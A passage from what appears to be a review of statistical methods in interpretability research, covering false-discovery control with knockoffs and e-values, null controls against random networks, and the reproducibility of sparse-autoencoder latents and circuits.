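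Correlated latents also make it less clear what a finding means. If one latent tracks sentiment and another tends to be active in the same reviews, both will pass a test that looks at one latent at a time. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) instead tests whether each variable is null, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. The paper's method, Model-X knockoffs, looks for variables that are not null while controlling the FDR. On genetic data from a British study of Crohn's disease, it made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

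The method pairs every real variable with an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that serves as a control. The copies must meet two conditions. First, exchanging any set of variables with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the variables and copies unchanged, which is called the swap property. A copy must therefore have the same correlations with the other variables as the original has. Second, the copies must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the originals contain. Researchers can guarantee this by making the copies without looking at the outcome.

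They then fit one model to the originals and copies together, and compare the importance of each variable with that of its copy. A common choice is

W = |β| − |β̃|,

where β is the variable's coefficient in the model and β̃ is the coefficient of its copy. A large positive W is evidence that the variable matters. For a null variable, the data give no way of telling the original from the copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of the null W values behave like independent coin flips.

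The negative values can therefore be used to estimate the number of false findings. For any cut-off t, about as many null variables will have W above t as have W below −t. The knockoff+ rule selects every variable with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target FDR. Because the top of this fraction is never less than 1, the rule selects either nothing or at least ten variables when q is 10%, and at least 20 when q is 5%.

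### A knockoff study of sentiment latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the third layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. Because the method needs more examples than variables, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activity. He fitted a Gaussian distribution to these latents, drew a copy of each from it, and trained a classifier on all 1,024 inputs to predict sentiment. W ranged from −0.445 to 1.553. At a target FDR of 10%, the cut-off was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The knockoff+ rule implies that at most 11 latents had W values of −0.158 or below.

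Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim does not follow, because a latent can also miss the cut-off if its effect is weak, if there are too few examples, or if another latent carries the same information. The procedure appears to have missed some related latents. Of the 512 values of W, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If null latents fall evenly on either side of zero, at most about 360 latents are null and at least about 150 carry information. The selected group probably contains about 116 of these, allowing for 10% false findings. The percentages also apply only to the most active 1.6% of the SAE's latents, which excludes any rare latent that predicts sentiment well.

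The paper says researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the FDR is an average over imagined repetitions of the whole study, and the share of false findings in any one run can be higher. For example, a procedure that reports nothing in nine runs out of ten, and only false findings in the tenth, has an FDR of 10%. Candès and colleagues warn that with correlated tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can often find nothing and sometimes produce a list with far more errors than its target suggests. Knockoffs are also generated at random, so a second set would produce a somewhat different list, and Enkhbayar used only one random seed.

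In theory, about half of all null latents should have negative W values, and the knockoff+ rule can't estimate the false findings without them. A latent has a W of −0.445 because its copy happened to get a larger coefficient. Enkhbayar describes the latents with the most negative values as "actively misleading", but these values give no reason to think that the latents mislead anyone.

Two other figures in the paper are weaker evidence than they seem. The first is a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the selected and rejected latents, meaning that their average W values are 1.79 standard deviations apart. But the cut-off itself creates a gap. Comparing the top quarter of 512 random draws from a normal distribution with the rest would give a d of about 2.7 by the same formula. The second figure is the classifier's accuracy of 77.4%, which Enkhbayar measured on the sentences used to train it.

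### Does the guarantee hold for sparse activations?

The paper claims to make no assumption of normality, but its abstract acknowledges that the guarantee relies on a Gaussian model of the latents. Real latents are not Gaussian. For example, latent 26371, one of the strongest findings, is active on only 5% of the sentences and exactly zero on the rest. A Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, which an ordinary latent cannot be. The swap property fails because the copy is easy to distinguish from the original.

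How much this matters is uncertain. In *Robust inference with knockoffs*, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) bounded the FDR when researchers have only an approximate model of their variables. They measure how strongly the data distinguish each null variable from its copy. If this measure stays below ε for every null variable, the FDR is at most q × e^ε, where q is the target FDR. With ε at 0.5, a 10% target becomes a limit of about 16%. But the analysis assumes that the real and modelled variables can take the same values, which is not true of a sparse latent and a Gaussian copy. They also cite simulations in which copies that matched only the averages and correlations of heavy-tailed variables failed to control the FDR.

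Other simulations are more encouraging. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) calls an accurate model of the variables "a very strong assumption", but found the procedure remarkably robust when the model was wrong. *ARK* (2023) tested copies based on an estimated distribution and found the FDR slightly above its 20% target in only a few settings. Both used smoothly distributed variables, so neither result establishes whether the procedure is as robust for latents that are zero most of the time. Enkhbayar could have checked this directly by inventing labels that depended on a few known latents and counting how many others the procedure selected.

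Even a perfect guarantee would only cover prediction of the labels. In this study, a latent is null if it adds nothing to the other 511 latents in predicting what human readers thought of a film. Pythia-70M was not classifying reviews, so it may not use a latent that predicts the labels well, and it may depend on one that the procedure excluded as redundant.

### Other ways of controlling errors

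Several researchers have since proposed methods that avoid modelling the latents. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE latents to find patterns in survey answers and other texts. Such a study might have a few hundred or a few thousand texts and tens of thousands of latents. Carlson records only whether each latent is active anywhere in a text, then limits the chance of making k or more false findings. Setting k to 1 gives the same protection as Bonferroni, and a higher k permits more discoveries. The procedure allows for any dependence between latents, but its guarantee is approximate and relies on a large sample. It can also use all the data for discovery, without setting half aside.

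Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses e-values instead of p-values to test whether ablating a latent damages the model's performance. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large sum is evidence against it. A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values, called e-BH, controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests. Researchers using e-values can also collect more data after seeing early results, which would invalidate ordinary p-values.

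Khera tested 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences with the right name. At a 5% target, e-BH selected six, five of which already had published interpretations that fitted the task. The standard rule requires each of the six to have an e-value of at least about 297. Gaussian knockoffs selected none from the same data. This may not be strong evidence about knockoffs in general, because at a 5% target the knockoff+ rule selects either no variables or at least 20, so it could not have selected only six. The two methods also test different hypotheses. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) warns that the e-BH guarantee needs care when researchers monitor many tests at once and use the results so far to decide when to stop.

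False findings are also common when a language model does the searching. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as a tendency to draw orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns that existing methods reported were false, depending on the method. Madras and colleagues then used half of the query budget to find patterns and the other half to test them with new queries, and applied e-BH to the results. This reduced the FDR to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same budget. Their method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss because it doesn't require researchers to fix the number of hypotheses in advance.

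Circuit research has fewer such tools. Asiaee offers Bonferroni-corrected intervals for researchers who scan many components, and names e-value methods as the next step. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, includes multiple testing for circuits among the methods statisticians could still develop.

### Searches that nobody counts

All these corrections depend on knowing how many tests the researchers ran. Researchers may try all 12 layers of GPT-2 small at five steering strengths, for a total of 60 attempts, and report only one experiment at one layer. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of producing a false finding, the chance of at least one would be 95%. Results from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. Trying different prompts and measures of success multiplies the number of attempts again.

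These choices can change a conclusion even when sampling error is small. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with several simplified versions of it. The test copied some internal activations from one image's run into another's, made the matching change in the simplified network, and measured how often the two networks still gave the same answer. One simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of being copied, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. At the 50% setting, one measure gave a score of 0.67 and another gave 0.58, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Researchers who tried every setting could report only the most favourable result.

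The same problem affects whole circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns against relying on single, unstable estimates of a circuit, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that circuit-level evidence does not hold under reasonable changes to the analysis. Checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look favourable is another uncounted search. Asiaee's intervals remain valid however often a researcher checks. Correcting for the choice of layer, prompt and metric is harder, because outsiders can count the attempts only if the researchers recorded them or fixed the analysis beforehand.

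### Do large effects make correction unnecessary?

Interpretability researchers could object that these methods suit medicine better than their own field. A hospital may have blood from only 150 patients, but a researcher can run a network on millions of sentences. With that much data, p-values stop being informative. In a million independent examples, a correlation of 0.005 would be 5 standard errors from zero and would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 latents, even though it explained only 0.0025% of the variation. Few latents are likely to have exactly zero correlation with anything, so almost all would pass with enough data. Effect size is then a better guide to whether a latent matters.

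The objection holds for some experiments. Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the name-completion task and found that patching them restored 96–97% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. About 100 runs were enough to show that the 13-head circuit restored at least 90%. Chance cannot plausibly account for an effect of that size. A Bonferroni correction for 32,768 candidates would require only about four times as many runs, by Asiaee's formula for a fixed number of runs.

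But many searches for latents use a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples, and sentences built from the same template may provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated sentences. At those sample sizes, the search itself can produce large estimates, as in the example at the start of this section. Researchers can only trust the size of an effect once they have measured it on data not used in the selection.

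An effect can also be large and pass a strict correction without meaning what it seems to mean. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for latents that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures from its successes on 300 name-completion prompts. Of the 24,576 latents they tested, 146 passed the Holm procedure, a slightly more powerful form of Bonferroni. The strongest, whose published label was "cryptographic keys", had a Cohen's d of 2.93 and was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes.

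The latent was responding to the word "keys". In 45 of the prompts, one person gave another "the keys", and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. The latent's association with failure was real, so no correction for multiple tests could have removed it. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi deleted the latent's contribution on the 45 prompts, accuracy fell slightly from 6.7% to 4.4% rather than recovering. They also repeated the analysis with five random sets of prompts. GPT-2 small failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts in every set, but this latent ranked first in only one.

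## What does a method report when there is nothing to find?

Corrections for multiple tests work only if each test is sound. If a method gives low p-values to many unrelated latents, the corrected list can still be mostly false findings. Researchers check for this with a null control. They run the full method on a case they have built to contain nothing to find, and see what it reports.

Laboratories routinely run a blank, which contains all the reagents but no specimen, and attribute any signal in it to contamination or the instrument. In the ovarian cancer dispute, Baggerly and colleagues used the readings at very low m/z values as a kind of blank.

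### Fitting random labels

A linear probe can separate examples perfectly even if their labels are meaningless. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways a linear rule can divide a set of points. In d dimensions, a linear rule can fit every possible labelling of up to d + 1 points, provided they are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). In two dimensions, a straight line can fit every labelling of three such points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four.

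Suppose a researcher has 2,000 prompts and a model with 4,096 activations per token. To fit the labels, the probe needs weights w and a constant b that satisfy one equation per prompt:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b = +1 or −1, depending on the label.

That makes 2,000 equations with 4,097 unknowns. If the activations are in general position, a solution exists whatever the labels are. The researcher could label the prompts by tossing a coin and still train a probe that gets all 2,000 right, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence that the activations contain the property.

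Cover's result also applies to larger datasets. The share of labellings of N points in d dimensions that a linear rule can fit equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 4,096 dimensions, the share is still one half at 8,194 prompts. With the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a probe can fit practically none of the labellings of 2,000 prompts perfectly, but it can still score well above 50% on random training labels. For example, an ordinary least-squares classifier with 1,024 inputs will get about 72% of 4,096 random training labels right. Enkhbayar's sentiment classifier had the same number of inputs and sentences, so its 77.4% accuracy on its own training data means little without a null control.

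Testing on held-out prompts solves this problem. A probe that has memorised coin tosses will get about half of any new prompts right, usually between 47% and 53% on a set of 1,000. Regularisation, which typically penalises large weights during training, makes memorising harder and often improves accuracy on new prompts, but researchers still need held-out data to know whether it has worked. As with batch effects, neither remedy helps if the true and false examples also differ in writing style.

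### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Researchers can measure overfitting by shuffling the labels among the examples and repeating the whole analysis, including any choice of layer or penalty. After a few hundred shuffles, they know what scores the method reaches by luck. But shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the text, including irrelevant ones, so a probe that has learned only the writing style will still easily beat its shuffled counterpart.

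*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a null control for probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

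| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All these scores come from held-out sentences, but most of the words in them also appear in the training sentences, so a probe can reuse tags it has memorised. The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising. Dropout, a popular form of regularisation that randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's first and second layers. The first had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

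Low selectivity can result from an overly flexible probe or from activations in which words are easy to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested its own probing method on a control task with random tags and got 74.48% accuracy, which made the method look unselective, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Activations carry information about which word the model is reading, and the easier that information is to extract, the easier the control task becomes.

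The most informative controls preserve the irrelevant pattern that most worries the researcher. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. This preserved the success rate at each position, just as shuffling diagnoses within each laboratory day would preserve any difference between days. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.263 AUROC for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

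Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. But high selectivity doesn't show that the network learned to represent the property, because some of the information may already have been in the input. To test that, researchers need an untrained network.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In the best-known null control in brain imaging, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, for a difference between when photographs were shown and when they were not. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

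About eight voxels would pass by chance alone, and the software smooths the image, so neighbouring voxels tend to pass together and look like an active region. No voxels passed after correction for multiple tests, even at a relaxed limit of 25%. These corrections were widely available, but only 60–75% of studies used them in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues surveyed for their full article.

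*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. At many layers, some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive at the 5% significance level, without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

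A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, and averaging these vectors over a sentence preserves some information about which words it contained. The probe can learn that sentences containing "terrible" tend to be negative, even though the network has learned nothing about films.

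The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result varies with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researchers have not corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
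- **Mismatch.** The researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by treating a decodable property as one that the network computes.

The BERT demonstration combines the first and the last. Null controls address much of the last, but they cannot distinguish between two explanations that fit a trained network equally well.

### Testing against random networks

The paper proposes a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

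p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were another random one, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the B random networks, so its chance of coming first would be 1 in B + 1. With 100 random networks, that chance is 1 in 101. If three of the random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 4%. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the 5% level, but only if the trained network beats them all.

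The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. On film-review sentiment, probes at every layer of the trained BERT did clearly better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from probes on the random networks. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The randomised networks for this task kept the model's trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and only the layers above were randomised. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% by the end of the random layers but rose slightly through the trained layers, so the trained network was clearly ahead by the final layers.

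The paper says that no dead-salmon findings can remain after a test against fully randomised networks. That claim is too strong, because up to one random network in 20 will still pass at the 5% level. Failing the test also doesn't show that the information is absent. BERT's activations do carry information about sentiment, and someone who wants to sort reviews can use it whether or not it came from training. Shuffled labels may therefore be an adequate null control for a claim that a property is decodable, but a claim that training taught the network to represent the property needs a comparison with untrained networks.

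### Partial resets and random rotations

Resetting only part of a network gives a more specific comparison. In the Pythia experiment, keeping the embeddings intact separated the information they held about each name from what the later layers added. A researcher could also reset a single block of layers to test whether a result depends on what those layers learned.

Randomly rotating the activations preserves all distances and angles but mixes the neurons together. An ordinary linear probe retrained on the rotated activations will do as well as before, so rotation is useless for testing whether a property is linearly decodable. But if someone claims that a particular neuron represents a concept, and neurons from randomly rotated activations match the concept equally well, the evidence does not favour that neuron.

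| Null control | What it preserves | What a better real result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among all examples | The network and the texts | Luck and overfitting |
| A random label for each word | The link between a word and its label | Memorising words alone |
| Labels shuffled within each position | The success rate at each position | Detecting position alone |
| Untrained network | The texts and the architecture | Structure that survives random layers |
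| Some layers reset | The other trained layers | An effect that does not depend on the reset layers |
| Random rotation | All distances and angles | An effect that any set of axes would show |

An untrained network resembles blood from a healthy donor more than a blank. It receives the usual text but has learned nothing from it, just as healthy blood contains the usual proteins but lacks the disease. A true blank would also remove the structure of the text.

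### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of control on SAEs they trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained network with the same network before training and with two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, one of which kept the trained embeddings. As a blank, they ran the trained model with every token, including repeats, replaced by a new random vector.

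Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, and 32 latents could be active at once. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe what activated them. They then gave Llama passages with certain words marked and had it use the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. A good score means the description predicts where the latent is active.

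For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the blank scored close to chance. Reconstruction accuracy was also often similar for the trained and random networks. The result doesn't hold equally at every size. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower relative to the trained ones, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models.

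A natural reply is that these latents may be real. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Suppose a vector x is a combination of a few features out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z is a list of mostly zero strengths. After multiplication by a random weight matrix W, the vector becomes

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and an SAE may be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network can make activations look sparser than its inputs, so some of the structure may come from the architecture. They leave open which effect matters more.

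One such latent, at layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B, responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes, so it tracked a real but simple property of the text. In trained networks, latents at later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, the range did not widen with depth.

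The reply therefore supports the claim that a latent tracks something in the text, but not the claim that a good score shows the network learned a concept. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average score cannot establish that SAEs succeed on trained networks, but they don't conclude that SAEs fail on them.

### Randomising the autoencoder

The SAE itself can also be partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, but limited how much some parts could learn. In the strictest versions, they set either the latents' directions or the patterns that activate them to random values and kept them fixed. In a milder version, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point.

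These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on several standard measures. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. An edit might, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about what language Parisians speak.

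The milder version accounts for most of the close matches but is not a very strict null control. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. Turning it by 37 degrees can raise its cosine similarity with that feature from about 0 to 0.6, so the SAE can still learn a considerable amount. With fixed directions, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62 and the SAE explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained one.

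The single-latent test is the least convincing of these measures because, at one setting, fixed random directions and the trained SAE both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

### A wrong chance level

Researchers sometimes calculate the chance level instead of measuring it, and a small mistake about the method can make the calculation wrong. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) studied whether a language model represents options it doesn't choose. The model, Gemma 4 31B, read the rules of a small maze and chose between two branches. Sion then used a probe to predict from the model's activations which of two states on the rejected branch led to a reward.

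Sion built the mazes in pairs. If state B was the right answer in one maze, state C was right in the other. The first plan counted a pair as a success only if the probe was right both times, and assumed that guessing would succeed in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs, which is correct if the two guesses are independent. But a probe with no information about the right answers might always give opposite answers within a pair. Its answers would then be either "B, then C" or "C, then B", so it would be right both times in 50% of pairs.

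In simulations of such a probe, the 25% rule reported a discovery every time. Sion found the mistake before collecting the activations for this experiment and changed the test to count individual mazes. Guessing is right on 50% of individual mazes on average, whether or not the answers within a pair are related.

The new test averaged the results within each family of related mazes, then compared the overall advantage over 50% with the values it would take if the sign of each family's advantage were random. Sion simulated 5,000 datasets with nothing to find for each kind of guessing. The test reported a false discovery in 2.46% of the datasets with independent guesses and 2.24% of those with opposite guesses, close to the intended 2.5%.

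An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how much a probe's apparent success can depend on the baseline. The probe had to choose among six states and be right in both mazes of a pair, and it succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs. This was significantly better than a probe that read only the average embedding of the prompt, which never succeeded. But a probe trained on permuted targets did just as well as the real one, and a classifier using simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5% of pairs. Sion had specified in advance that the probe must beat all the baselines, so the experiment counted as a failure.

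### When the method finds nothing

A method that reports nothing on a null control may be insensitive. Laboratories therefore also run positive controls, such as samples with a known amount of the substance added. In Sion's first run of the redesigned experiment, the probe performed at chance on the rejected branch. But on the chosen branch, which served as the positive control, it identified a state only 39.9% of the time. Sion had set a minimum of 80%, so the run could not count as evidence that the model ignored the rejected branch. With more data and a different layer, the probe reached 88.6% on the positive control, but its 52.1% accuracy on the rejected branch was still not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.18).

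Korznikov and colleagues gave SAEs a similar test, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

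## Does a second measurement give the same feature, and does its label fit?

Null and positive controls test whether a method can distinguish a real feature from no feature, but not whether a second run would find the same feature or whether its label is correct. Medical laboratories answer the equivalent questions before anyone relates a marker to a disease. In *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer*, Dobbin, Cesano and colleagues (2016) place analytical validation before clinical validation and utility, and explain that early work concentrates on technical reproducibility and sources of technical variation.

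Developers of a blood test check that repeated readings agree within and between laboratories. They also find the test's detection limit, the lowest concentration it can reliably distinguish from a blank. A PSA test for use after prostate surgery needs a low detection limit. Developers test for interference by adding substances that might disturb the reading. High doses of biotin, for example, make some blood tests read too low. To verify a short list of proteins, researchers might measure each one with an antibody that binds only to it.

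| Laboratory check | Equivalent test on a network |
|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement in one laboratory | Retrain the SAE with another random seed, or rerun the circuit search on resampled prompts |
| Repeat it in other laboratories | Change the SAE's size or training text, or the settings of the circuit search |
| Find the detection limit | Find the weakest activity at which the label still fits |
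| Test for interference | Look for other inputs that activate the latent, and for other latents that take over its role |
| Verify a short list with a targeted assay | Test the short list with new labelled prompts, a separate probe or exact patching |

### How many latents recur?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

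The numbering of latents in one SAE doesn't correspond to the numbering in the other, so a recurrence figure depends on the rule used to match them. Every latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired latents one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

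By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia-160M reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two "shared" latents can differ considerably. But the threshold is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with a given latent.

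*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent recurred across them. A latent counted as recurring in another SAE if any decoder vector there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own, regardless of the encoder. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. With a stricter threshold, fewer latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and more recurred in at most 5%.

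The 75% and 42% figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different models, layers, SAE sizes and matching rules. Requiring one-to-one pairs probably explains little of the gap, since both teams got nearly the same matches without it.

The design of the SAE matters more. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that such earlier reports of high recurrence came from smaller SAEs with a penalty on total activity, the common version described at the start. Their own SAEs instead kept a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token. Gerasimov and colleagues compared both designs at similar sparsity. With the penalty, only 0.3% of latents almost never recurred, against 9.8% with the fixed number, but the SAE was less accurate, explaining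 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%.

Both teams held the training text constant, so their figures show only the effect of the starting weights. There is less evidence on other changes. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* informally compares two SAEs that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Of 22 safety-related latents Anthropic listed for the SAE with 1 million latents, 7 had a counterpart in its list for the SAE with 34 million. A commenter replied that the lists were probably not exhaustive, which would make 7 an underestimate.

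How often a latent fires also depends on how close the text is to the SAE's training data. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran an SAE with 131,000 latents on 10 million tokens of web text, and 30% of the latents were active 200 times or fewer. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 15%. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, the share was only about 10% on the web text, which suggests that larger SAEs learn more latents specific to their training data.

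### How much do circuits change?

A circuit search usually scores each edge, or connection between two components, by its effect on the model's answer. It averages each edge's scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much the circuit changes when researchers repeat the search. It compares circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

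Repeating the search on 100 bootstrap samples, which redraw the original prompts with replacement, gave an average index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.790 for fresh prompts from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks. The bootstrap figure may be lower partly because each sample repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the others. The paper tentatively suggests reporting a circuit as stable only if its index under bootstrap resampling is at least 0.8.

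Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task where Llama 3.2 1B completes a date with a later year, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well but shared only three edges, so their index was 0.086. Differences in size also lower the index, which would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one.

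Some of this variation comes from approximate scoring. Measuring an edge's effect exactly requires patching the edge and rerunning the model, so most searches estimate the effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in an activation. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a typical edge varied between prompts by about half its average size, while the simplest gradient estimate often varied by more than its average.

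Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced this error. A popular method changes the input gradually from an altered prompt to the original in K steps and records the gradient gₖ at each step. If the activation goes from a₀ to a_K, its score is the sum of

gₖ × (a_K − a₀) / K,

which treats the activation as if it changed equally at every step. Wu and colleagues replaced the equal share with the actual change, gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ). On samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits they found overlapped at least as much as those from the older method, and often more.

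Better scoring can't remove all the variation, because some of it comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each prompt in a grammar task, and the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to the wording of the sentence. Circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. This is compatible with the high overlap under paraphrasing, because a search that averages over many prompts can hide differences between individual prompts.

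Dobbin and colleagues draw the same distinction in medicine, between technical variation in an assay and natural differences between patients. A laboratory separates the two by measuring the same sample twice. Circuit researchers can likewise rerun the search within one sentence template before comparing templates. Low overlap between the circuits found within a template suggests that the measurement is unreliable. If overlap is low only between templates, the claim "this circuit performs the task" is probably too broad.

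### A label has precision and recall

When we label a latent, we make a claim about both its precision, the share of passages activating the latent that fit the label, and its recall, the share of passages fitting the label that activate the latent. If we treat the latent as a test for what the label describes, precision is the test's positive predictive value and recall is its sensitivity.

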